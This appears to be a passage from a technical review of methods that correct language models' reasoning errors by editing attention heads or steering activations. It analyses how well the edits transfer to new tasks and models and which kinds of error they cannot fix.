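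Such tests should count corrected and spoiled answers separately. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) did this with a Llama-3.1-8B model answering medical exam questions. The model already reasoned step by step, so the edits could gain little by eliciting reasoning. They changed the residual stream rather than single heads. Liu focused on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong. A probe distinguished errors on these questions from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

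Being able to read the errors didn't help to correct them. Liu tried 29 settings for adding fixed vectors on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Ten alternative prompts didn't reliably raise it either, and the best gained 0.6 points. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu reran, so the edits affected the model without improving it. Removing the direction associated with the errors corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177. A small trained network, which could adapt its change to the model's current state, corrected 140 and spoiled 104. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 7.4 points for a majority vote over ten unedited answers.

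## Do the edits carry over to new tasks and new models?

TCR carries over fairly well to new tasks that resemble its training tasks, but it adds less than two points on ordinary word problems. Each new model needs its own search for heads. It is less clear whether TCR works on problems with more hops than its selector was trained on.

### Longer problems than those in training

Li and colleagues tested TCR on four tasks at several lengths, and it generally raised accuracy. They collected the selector's training data from roughly 20,000 problems per task, but they don't report how long those problems were. If some were 50-event coin problems, the results on 50-event problems don't show whether TCR transfers to longer chains.

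They ran a clearer test of length on another method, LoFiT. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, use the same kind of edit as ITI, a fixed vector added to selected heads at every token, but they learn the vectors through training. They begin by multiplying every head's output z by adjustable factors:

z_new = (1 + A) ⊙ z

A is a list of numbers as long as z, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If z is (2, −1) and A is (0.5, 0), the new output is (3, −1). Training adjusts A in every head to make the right answers more likely, while a penalty pushes the entries of A towards zero. LoFiT keeps the heads with the largest A, discards A itself and trains an offset v for each of those heads:

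z_new = z + v

The model's weights stay frozen. Yin and colleagues edited 96 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2-7B, using 96 × 128 = 12,288 offset values and at most 500 training examples per task.

Li and colleagues trained LoFiT on problems of one length at a time, then tested it on long ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the numbered columns show how many events or sentences the training problems had.

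| Model and test | Unedited | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 50 coin events | 48.3 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 60.4 |
| Phi-3, 50 coin events | 51.2 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 30 sentences of objects | 52.0 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 54.0 | – | – | 56.0 |
| Phi-3, 30 sentences of objects | 30.9 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 38.3 | – | – | 45.0 |

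In every row, LoFiT did best when the training problems were as long as the test problems. Offsets trained on 10-event coin problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by only 1.5 points, while those trained on 50-event problems raised it by 7.5. In object counting, training on the shortest problems lowered the same model's accuracy by 7.5 points. Most differences between neighbouring columns are too small to mean much, because a score on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points.

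TCR beat the best LoFiT result in each row by 2.0 to 6.7 points, even in object counting, a task LoFiT had trained on and TCR's selector had not. However, the selector was trained on errors collected over about 100,000 problems, and Li and colleagues don't say how many examples they gave LoFiT.

### Does the selector still pick a working head?

Li and colleagues tested each selector on 500 errors from the five training tasks and 200 from the two held-out tasks, object counting and counting students. The table shows how often editing the selected head fixed the error.

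| Model | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.6% | 53.4% |
| Phi-3 | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 80.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 82.2% |

The LLaMA3-8B-Instruct selector's performance fell the most on the held-out tasks, where it did only 8.5 points better than choosing a candidate head at random. Random choice worked 27.0% of the time on these tasks, compared with no more than 24% on the training tasks. The candidate heads were therefore just as useful on the new tasks, but the selector had mostly lost its ability to choose between them.

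The types of error in its training data may explain this. Li and colleagues trained each selector only on its own model's key errors, and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct usually fails the coin task when it copies the final state. Its selector therefore never trained on wrong names, which account for 78.9% of the model's errors in object counting. The other three models make wrong-name errors on the coin task, so their selectors had trained on the main error in object counting. Separate hit rates for the two held-out tasks would help test this explanation.

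Some of the drop could also come from errors that no candidate could fix, since Li and colleagues don't mention removing them from the held-out tasks as well.

### Accuracy on the held-out tasks

Each cell gives accuracy in percent for the unedited model, TCR and TCR-gold, in that order.

| Model | Object counting | Counting students |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.0 / 56.0 / 76.0 | 41.1 / 46.0 / 54.5 |
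| Phi-3 | 30.9 / 45.0 / 45.0 | 72.0 / 76.0 / 82.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 68.8 / 67.8 / 76.4 | 4.5 / 7.8 / 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 / 88.1 / 90.0 | 98.0 / 99.0 / 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 47.7 / 54.1 / 63.7 | 72.4 / 75.8 / 77.2 |

Across the five models, TCR gained an average of 5.0 points on the training tasks and 4.3 on the held-out tasks, so most of the benefit carried over. The main exception was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, whose average gain fell from 8.6 points on the training tasks to just over 1 on the held-out ones.

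In object counting, accuracy with TCR fell from 68.8% to 67.8%, the only decline in the 35 comparisons. Li and colleagues' claim that TCR "consistently improves" on ordinary generation is therefore slightly too strong. The one-point drop could easily be chance, but TCR clearly didn't help here. With the oracle detector, the same selector raised accuracy to 76.4%, so missed errors and false alarms probably lowered accuracy more than poor choices of head did.

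Other methods trained on the same five tasks transferred less well. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Method | Object counting | Counting students |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| LoFiT | 53.8% | 40.3% |
| Train the model to write the correct tokens | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Train the whole model to choose heads | 45.8% | 28.0% |
| Freeze the model and train a new output layer to choose heads | 52.6% | 41.9% |
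| TCR | 56.0% | 46.0% |

With Phi-3, TCR gained 14.1 points in object counting and 4.0 in counting students, while LoFiT gained 2.3 and lost 3.5. But with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DoLa, which needs no training data, reached 48.7% in counting students, 2.7 points more than TCR.

The held-out tasks are also fairly close to the training tasks. In all seven, the model works through a list and writes one line for each item, following worked examples in the prompt. The student-counting and folder-navigation tasks both include Python code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that five training tasks are few and suggest adding more varied ones.

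### Do different tasks need different heads?

Li and colleagues argue that LoFiT transfers poorly because it picks heads for a particular task, whereas ep heads behave similarly across tasks. To test how much LoFiT depends on its choice of heads, Yin and colleagues selected heads for one task and trained the offsets on another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE (a test of reasoning from altered facts), accuracy was consistently lower than with heads selected for the task itself, by up to 10 points. On CLUTRR, a set of family-relationship puzzles, heads from another task worked about as well.

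Editing randomly chosen heads also worked surprisingly well. Averaged over three models and three tasks, LoFiT reached 73.4% with its selected heads and 69.4% with random ones, while the unedited models scored about 38.5%. Random heads therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the gain achieved with selected heads. Training the edit mattered far more than choosing the heads, as in Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness.

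A simpler reason for the difference in transfer is that LoFiT adds the same vectors to every token of every problem, while TCR chooses among its candidate heads at each uncertain token. The same candidates can therefore correct several kinds of error. Running TCR with random candidate heads would show how much the search for ep heads contributes to transfer.

An edit that doesn't help on other tasks may still be harmless. After Yin and colleagues trained LoFiT on TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B-Chat scored 76.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.5% unedited, and 40.5% on MMLU, compared with 40.3%. ITI lowered the scores to 72.7% and 37.3%.

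### Ordinary word problems

Big-GSM is a harder variant of GSM8K whose problems need more reasoning hops. Li and colleagues used it to test TCR on more natural language, with the selector they had trained on the five original tasks. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 52.5% to 53.9% for Phi-3.

TCR removed only 3% to 4% of the failures, compared with 12% and 7% for the same models on the seven main tasks. The reported variation was ±0.4 and ±0.5 points for the two Qwen scores and ±1.3 and ±0.7 for the two Phi-3 scores. If these are standard deviations over three runs, the Qwen gain is larger than random sampling would usually produce, but the Phi-3 gain could be due to chance.

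The cause of the smaller gains is hard to identify. Word problems involve errors that the selector wasn't trained on, such as setting up the wrong calculation. Their solutions are also worded more freely, so the entropy detector has more harmless choices to flag. Li and colleagues give no TCR-gold result for Big-GSM, so we can't separate the effect of poor detection from the effect of editing heads that don't help.

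### COMPASS on harder and altered problems

Dutta and colleagues tested transfer by applying the heads, directions and strength that COMPASS had found on one set of problems, unchanged, to another. They used the GSM8K settings on GSM-Plus, a set of 10,552 altered GSM8K problems, and the MATH settings on HARP, which has 4,780 problems from US competitions. They dropped the 1,319 GSM-Plus problems that have no answer, leaving 9,233.

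| Model and transfer | Gain on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Gain on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K to GSM-Plus | 16.9 points | 60.4% to 71.1% | 10.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K to GSM-Plus | 13.6 points | 65.6% to 80.4% | 14.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH to HARP | 2.8 points | 21.5% to 22.7% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH to HARP | 22.6 points | 35.4% to 49.1% | 13.7 points |

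Each model's gain was either small on both MATH-500 and HARP or large on both. Llama's 1.2-point gain on HARP is about 57 more correct answers out of 4,780. That would be within two standard errors of zero if about 800 answers had switched between right and wrong, which is plausible because the edit increased the average answer length from 366 to 750 tokens.

Transfer of this kind is weak evidence that COMPASS repairs reasoning. COMPASS mainly gets models to show their working, which should help on any mathematics test where the prompt asks for a bare answer. Both pairs of tests are in mathematics, so they don't show whether editing the same heads would help with other tasks, such as logic puzzles.

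### CREST on code, science and planning

CREST shortens long reasoning by suppressing checks and changes of approach. Zhang and colleagues tested it more broadly, fitting its directions on MATH-500 alone and then using them on programming problems, science questions and calendar planning.

| Model and test | Unedited | CREST | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, LiveCodeBench (code) | 56.3% | 59.3% | −12% |
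| DeepSeek-R1-32B, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.3% | 40.9% | −13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, calendar planning | 77.1% | 78.7% | −20% |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench (code) | 66.5% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2% | 70.2% | −6% |
| Qwen3-30B, calendar planning | 66.2% | 68.1% | −2% |

Accuracy rose in five of the six rows and stayed level in the other. The largest gain, 8.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, is hard to interpret because the model's score without the edits is so low. Guessing would give 25% on this four-choice test, and the same model solves 62% of AIME problems. The model may have left many answers unfinished or written them in a form that the grading software didn't recognize. If so, shorter reasoning could raise the score without improving any reasoning step.

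The token savings transferred well to DeepSeek-R1-32B but hardly at all to Qwen3-30B outside the science questions. Some transfer is unsurprising, since reasoning models write "Wait" and "Alternatively" in every subject. These results come from steering about 38% of the heads, so they don't show that editing a few heads would carry over as widely.

### MAGS needs a new fit for each domain

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues fitted MAGS separately for each kind of problem. They used the Math-Instruct data for MATH-500, GSM8K's own training problems for GSM8K, and the APPS programming problems for both code tests. The code results are therefore a modest example of transfer within a domain. With the APPS fit, Llama gained 4.3 points on HumanEval and 1.2 on MBPP, though both gains were small compared with their margins of error.

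The paper lists as an open question whether the edits transfer between tasks, such as from arithmetic to symbolic reasoning. Fitting the edits again requires paired solutions, which may be hard to collect when examples are scarce or answers are difficult to check.

### Why every model needs its own search

The candidate heads for TCR differ greatly between models, as the lists for four of them show:

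| Model | Candidate heads, by layer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Layer 0: 1, 3, 6, 7, 15; layer 1: 13; layer 3: 11, 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Layer 0: 3, 7, 14, 15, 18, 23, 27; layer 14: 2; layer 19: 36; layer 20: 34 |
| Phi-3 | Layer 1: 9; layer 2: 27; layer 4: 4; layer 7: 19; layer 12: 5, 8; layer 13: 21; layer 15: 6; layer 21: 20 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Layer 0: 3; layer 1: 23; layer 4: 25; layer 6: 21; layer 10: 17; layer 11: 12, 20; layer 13: 18, 19; layer 17: 24 |

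A head's number has no meaning beyond its own model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If heads 3 and 7 swapped places along with all their matrices, the model would produce exactly the same text. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the heads form four groups of seven that share keys and values, the number of equivalent orderings for a single layer is

4! × (7!)^4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^16

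Which head takes on which role depends partly on the random weights at the start of training. Even if two separately trained models both learn a role, there is no reason to expect it in the same head.

The two Qwen2.5 models nevertheless share three candidates, heads 3, 7 and 15 of layer 0. If the seven layer 0 heads on the larger model's list had been picked at random from the 40 in that layer, we would expect about one match with the smaller model's list, and three or more about 3% of the time. The overlap could be a coincidence, and heads with the same number may do different jobs in the two models. Comparing which tokens they attend to would be a better test.

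Heads should be easier to match between two models when one is a further-trained version of the other, because training starts from the existing weights and leaves the heads in place. DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) comes from the Qwen2.5 family. Li and colleagues found its strongest ep head for each of three tasks: head 7 of layer 0 for coin flips, head 6 of layer 0 for addition and subtraction, and head 8 of layer 4 for object counting. The two layer 0 heads are also on the list for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two random heads from that layer would both be on the list less than 3% of the time, so some heads may well have kept their roles through the extra training. A developer could try an existing list first on a closely related model, but the selector would still need testing because the new model may make different mistakes.

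### TCR on a model that checks its own work

For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Li and colleagues used a simpler version of TCR. They used ten errors to find the strongest ep head for each task, then switched off that one head whenever entropy exceeded 0.4.

| Task | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip parity, 50 events | 63.3% to 66.9% | 1,634 to 1,365 |
| Addition and subtraction, 50 numbers | 38.9% to 44.1% | 1,766 to 1,454 |
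| Object counting, 30 sentences | 28.5% to 31.7% | 1,819 to 1,689 |
| Average | 43.6% to 47.6% | 1,740 to 1,503 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by an average of 4.0 points, and answers became 13.6% shorter on average. This suggests that knock-outs can help reasoning models, but it doesn't test transfer between tasks, because the researchers chose each head using errors from the task it was tested on. The average accuracy gain is also uncertain. If each task again had 100 problems, the standard error could be as high as 3.9 points, though it would be lower if both versions of the model answered the same problems.

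Li and colleagues suggest that the edit complements the model's own checking. If it prevents some mistakes, the model has fewer to find and correct, so its answers get shorter. But the edit could instead suppress the checks, as CREST does, since the model may be uncertain when it decides whether to write "Wait". Counting checks and first errors separately would distinguish these explanations. Some of the gain could also come from answers that now finish within the token limit, as with CREST. Li and colleagues don't report the limit for this experiment.

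### Why stronger models gain less

TCR raised Qwen3-8B's seven-task average by only 1.6 points, partly because there was little left to fix. The unedited model already scored 98.7% on the coin task and 98.0% in counting students. Suppose that an edit removes a share f of the errors at each step. Under the earlier assumption of independent, equally reliable steps, a model with accuracy A gains

gain = A^(1−f) − A

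For an edit that removes a third of the step errors, the gain depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 21.5% | 11.5 points |
| 30% | 44.8% | 14.8 points |
| 50% | 63.0% | 13.0 points |
| 80% | 86.2% | 6.2 points |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 points |

The same edit can therefore look weak both on a model that is already very accurate and on one that almost always fails. For example, Phi-3 gained only 3 points on 50-number addition, but it started at 1.0% accuracy.

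Multiplication is a fairer comparison because Li and colleagues gave the stronger models longer numbers. If we solve the formula for f, we find that TCR removed about 14% of the step errors in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-3, 13% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 12% in Qwen3-8B. With only 100 problems per model, such close agreement is partly luck, and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct doesn't fit the pattern because it solved none of the problems with or without TCR. But on this task there is no sign that the edit is much less effective in the stronger models.

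Qwen3-8B also had more room to improve on these harder problems, where TCR-gold raised its accuracy by 22.4 points. Adjusting problem length so that every model starts at about the same accuracy would show whether the edits help less as models improve. Li and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, citing limited computing resources.

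## Which errors can head edits not fix?

Most failures in the TCR experiments remained even when an oracle gave the location of every error. In some cases, the model may have no mechanism for producing the right token. In others, the detector misses the error, or catches it but editing the chosen heads doesn't help. Some mistakes, such as a wrong plan, can't be traced to a single token.

### When accuracy stays near zero

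LLaMA3-8B-Instruct solved none of the multiplication problems, whether unedited, with TCR or with TCR-gold. This may be because the model can't do this kind of multiplication. According to Li and colleagues, knocking out a head works because it stops that head from suppressing a correct pathway, so it can't help if no such pathway exists.

Another explanation is that each solution contained several errors and TCR fixed only some of them. One remaining error is enough to make the product wrong, so accuracy could stay at zero even if many steps improved.

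Phi-3's results on 50-number addition show how this could happen. TCR raised its accuracy from 1.0% to 4.0%. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, accuracy per step rose from 91.2% to 93.8%:

0.010^(1/50) = 0.912

0.040^(1/50) = 0.938

TCR therefore removed about 30% of Phi-3's step errors, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same task. Yet Qwen's score rose by more than twice as many points. To solve half the problems, Phi-3 would have to make about 85% fewer step errors. These estimates are rough, since Phi-3's gain is three problems in 100.

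TCR may have similarly reduced LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's step errors in multiplication, even though the model's measured accuracy was zero. Wrong digits and wrong shifts account for 92.9% of its multiplication errors, and these are also the main errors in the models that TCR helped. With the oracle, TCR removed about 36% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's step errors in multiplication. If LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's true accuracy were 0.01%, the same reduction would raise it to about 0.3%, or less than one correct answer in 300 attempts.

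Occasional slips can't easily explain such a low score. With a six-digit multiplier, the model only has to pick six digits and shift six results. If the errors were spread evenly, each of those 12 steps would have to fail more than half the time to bring accuracy down to even 0.01%. It seems more likely that the model nearly always fails at one or two steps, such as shifting a result five places, and it may have no reliable way to do them.

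However, knock-outs correct some of the model's multiplication errors. Li and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.195 for its wrong tokens on this task and 0.104 for the tokens that knock-outs had corrected. They don't say how long these problems were or what share of the errors a knock-out could fix.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could give the model a correct solution up to each digit and shift, then check whether it writes the right next token, first with all heads on and then with each head switched off in turn. If one step fails on nearly every problem regardless of which head is off, no single knock-out can fix it. A simpler check is whether the first error comes later in the solution when TCR is on. Researchers could also count the errors that no candidate head could fix in each task, since the small overall share could hide one task with a much larger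 share.

Another possible test is to reword the problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under a different wording from those that recur under every wording. If LLaMA3-8B-Instruct could do the multiplication when the prompt described the steps differently, it would have a working method that the candidate heads did not activate under the original wording.

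### Errors the detector misses

With the oracle detector, TCR solved 4.0 to 12.8 more problems per 100, depending on the model. This is the most a better detector could add without changing the heads or the selector. Part of the gain comes from avoiding false alarms rather than catching more errors.

The benefit of oracle detection varies widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the oracle added 20.8 points on the coin task and 20.0 on object counting. But Phi-3 scored the same with both detectors on addition (4.0%) and object counting (45.0%), so better detection wouldn't help it on those tasks.

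When Qwen3-8B does multiplication, TCR misses many errors that it could fix. The wrong tokens have an average entropy of 0.059, so at most 19% of them could be above the detection threshold. TCR-gold gained 22.4 points on this task, but TCR gained only 4.6 with its entropy detector, about a fifth of the possible gain.

The same model is even more certain of its mistakes in last-letter concatenation. The average entropy of its wrong tokens there is so close to zero that it must have given each of the 100 sampled errors a probability above 99%. It is about as certain of its correct tokens, so lowering the threshold would help little.

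One possible cause is that the model has to add a letter to a growing string such as "nddobe" but processes the string as tokens that may each contain several letters. It could easily put the letters in the wrong order without being uncertain. Putting spaces between the letters would test this.

Head edits can sometimes correct confident errors. Where knock-outs fixed Qwen3-8B's last-letter errors, the corrected tokens had an average entropy of only 0.011, so the model switched from being nearly certain of a wrong token to being nearly certain of the right one. But TCR-gold raised accuracy on this task only from 67.5% to 71.0%, leaving about nine-tenths of the failures.

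Models also make confident mistakes on factual questions that they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as what the national animal of Greenland is. It took questions that a model consistently got right and looked for prompts with the same meaning that made the model answer wrongly. It found confident errors of this kind in 9% to 43% of cases. Existing methods for reducing errors worked disproportionately badly on these cases, and a probe designed to detect them did 1% to 5% better. A similar probe might catch some of the errors that TCR's entropy detector misses.

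### Errors that TCR finds but doesn't correct

A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows where detection isn't the main limit. Let A be the unedited accuracy, k the share of errors that belong to the key types, and s the share of test errors that the selected head fixed. If TCR-gold fixes a share s of the key errors and none of the others, then, with independent steps,

expected accuracy = A^(1 − k·s)

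Here s is 79.6%, the selector's average over the five training tasks.

| Task | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy with TCR-gold |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip parity | 76% | 81.2% |
| Multiplication | 82% | 58.3% |
| Last-letter concatenation | 28% | 23.0% |
| Folder navigation | 73% | 71.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 69% | 62.0% |

The estimate is within about 7 points on four of the tasks but 24 points too high on multiplication. The selector may do worse on multiplication. Its 79.6% figure also excludes errors that no candidate head could fix, and these may be more common in multiplication.

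The error counts seem to cover only the first mistake in each failed solution, so repairs could also expose later errors. After TCR fixes a wrong digit, for example, the model may still add up the results wrongly at the end.

Interventions that don't edit heads also leave many detected errors uncorrected. When Sun and colleagues inserted an extra step into a model's text, it corrected only 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that their classifier had flagged.

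The warning may have come too late. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, the internal vectors for right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first and diverged near the end. Classifiers that used the first two or three steps had an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, compared with 0.83 for those that used the last steps. By then, the mistake may be several lines back, and TCR can't rewrite those lines because it changes only the next token. To fix it, the software would have to return to an earlier step and generate the rest again.

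The classifier was also less reliable on other benchmarks. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. Even on GSM8K, it was only 0.60 when the prompt didn't specify a format.

Sun and colleagues had more success when they intervened during the solution. They averaged the model's vectors at each step of correct solutions, then pushed the model back towards that average whenever it strayed too far. This edit changed the residual stream, not individual heads. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps (13 more correct answers out of 171) and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven (five more out of 65). It hardly changed on shorter problems.

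An edit can also fail because the signal for an error overlaps with signals the model needs. In Liu's experiments on medical questions, about 88% of the direction associated with the errors was shared with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Pushing the model along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The direction for refusing requests, a behavior that steering can control, had almost no such overlap. Two behaviors are too few to establish a general rule.

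Detecting errors can be useful even without a way to correct them, because software can withhold doubtful answers. Liu's error-detection probe had an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions, which is modest but better than the five uncertainty measures it was compared with.

### Mistakes with no single wrong token

Researchers can search for ep heads only if they know which token is right. That is easy in the coin task but less clear in word problems. For example, a model could misread "Lila has 4 more lemons than Alan" as "Lila has 4 lemons" and still do all the later arithmetic correctly. A good solution could also start in many ways, with different wording or order of steps, so there is no single right token whose probability a knock-out should raise.

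Researchers could instead sample many continuations from each step and see where the share of correct answers drops. If 70% of continuations from the end of step 3 reach the right answer but only 10% from the end of step 4, the solution probably went wrong in step 4. But searching for heads this way would take far more compute than the search behind TCR, which takes one forward pass per head. With 784 heads and 20 continuations for each, the model would have to generate 15,680 continuations to study one error.

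This approach would still need answers that software can grade, as COMPASS and MAGS do, but an essay or a research plan rarely has one correct answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on such tasks because it relies on an average path through correct solutions.

It can even be unclear whether a plan is wrong. *V-REX* (2025) tests models on visual problems in which they plan a series of questions about an image and answer them. Final accuracy fell steadily as models gave more wrong intermediate answers, but it did not fall steadily as they made more wrong planning steps, possibly because some models had found a completely different approach that worked. An edit that pushed the model back to the expected plan could spoil such a solution.

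Changing a model's plan partway through may also be difficult. Liu cites earlier work in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though its internal state still showed uncertainty.

Missing knowledge is a more basic limit, because switching off a head can't supply a fact the model never learned. When Simhi and colleagues steered models on factual questions, errors fell by up to 22% where the model could answer correctly under another prompt, but by less than 8% where it couldn't. They tested steering rather than switching off heads, but neither method adds information to the model.

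In Liu's data, 21.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to medical questions contained factual errors, and 34.5% used correct facts but faulty logic. Another 31.0% were on questions that the model usually got right, and the rest were unclear. The split between factual and logical errors is uncertain because the human experts often disagreed about it. Liu's fixed steering failed to reduce the errors on questions that the model usually got right, even though these should be the easiest to correct, since the model can clearly reach the right answer.

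When a model acts as an agent, its mistakes can also have effects outside the text. If an agent deletes the wrong file, correcting its next token won't restore the file. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how well agents recover from errors in three environments. Without help, no model fully recovered in more than 21% of its runs in any environment. Even with a repair plan, the models fully recovered in only 72 of 1,437 runs. In one environment, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a plan but never fully recovered.

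### Mistakes that models correct themselves

A head edit adds little if the model would have corrected the error anyway. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied such corrections in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* by inserting arithmetic errors into the thinking of four reasoning models. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's thinking with the error 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-32B continued from this error and concluded that she makes $20 a day, but in its final answer it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18.

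The three DeepSeek models reached the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems with inserted errors. They corrected the error during their thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error during its thinking more often, in 42.7% of the problems, and reached the right answer after wrong thinking in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues attribute these recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model repeats the calculation when it writes its final answer. The researchers tested this by hiding the question, and DeepSeek-R1-32B still recovered in 66.8% of cases. But in their example, the model's thinking still includes the 16 eggs, the three eaten and the four used for baking, so the model could redo the calculation without the question.

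Models were much less likely to recover from their own errors than from errors inserted into their reasoning. On ordinary GSM8K problems, they reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in 0.2% to 1.9% of all cases, which is about 5% to 11% of the cases where the reasoning was wrong. This makes sense because a model that can normally add 3 and 4 will probably correct an inserted error in that sum, but it may well repeat a mistake of its own. Tests with inserted errors are therefore likely to overstate how well models correct themselves.

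The same difference appears with steering meant to encourage checking. Phan and colleagues derived a vector from the recoveries and added it to the residual stream. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% on GSM8K problems with inserted errors, but on the 30 ordinary problems of AIME 2024, two models solved one more problem each and the other two didn't improve. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on AIME reflect missing knowledge, which more checking can't supply.

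Spotting a mistake can be harder for a model than avoiding it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models were substantially worse at recognizing an incorrect line of thought than at solving the same question from scratch.

Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as instruction-tuned ones. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often. Head edits are therefore probably most useful for instruction-tuned models on long calculations, where the errors are local and the models seldom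 correct them.

| Kind of error | Likely outcome of a head edit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip, model uncertain | Often fixes the token | Li and colleagues: selected heads fixed 75% to 87% of test errors on the training tasks |
| Local slip, model confident | TCR misses it, though a knock-out might work | Qwen3-8B's multiplication: 4.6 points gained with TCR, 22.4 with the oracle |
| Several slips in one problem | Fixes some, but the answer usually stays wrong | Phi-3's addition: 1.0% to 4.0% |
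| Step the model can't do | No improvement | Possibly LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's multiplication: 0.0% throughout |
| Wrong plan or misread question | Probably no improvement | No direct test; TCR gained less than two points on word problems |
| Missing knowledge | Little or no improvement | Simhi and colleagues: steering reduced these errors by less than 8% |
| Slip the model can easily redo | Little need for an edit | Phan and colleagues: DeepSeek models recovered from 55% to 78% of inserted errors without openly correcting them |
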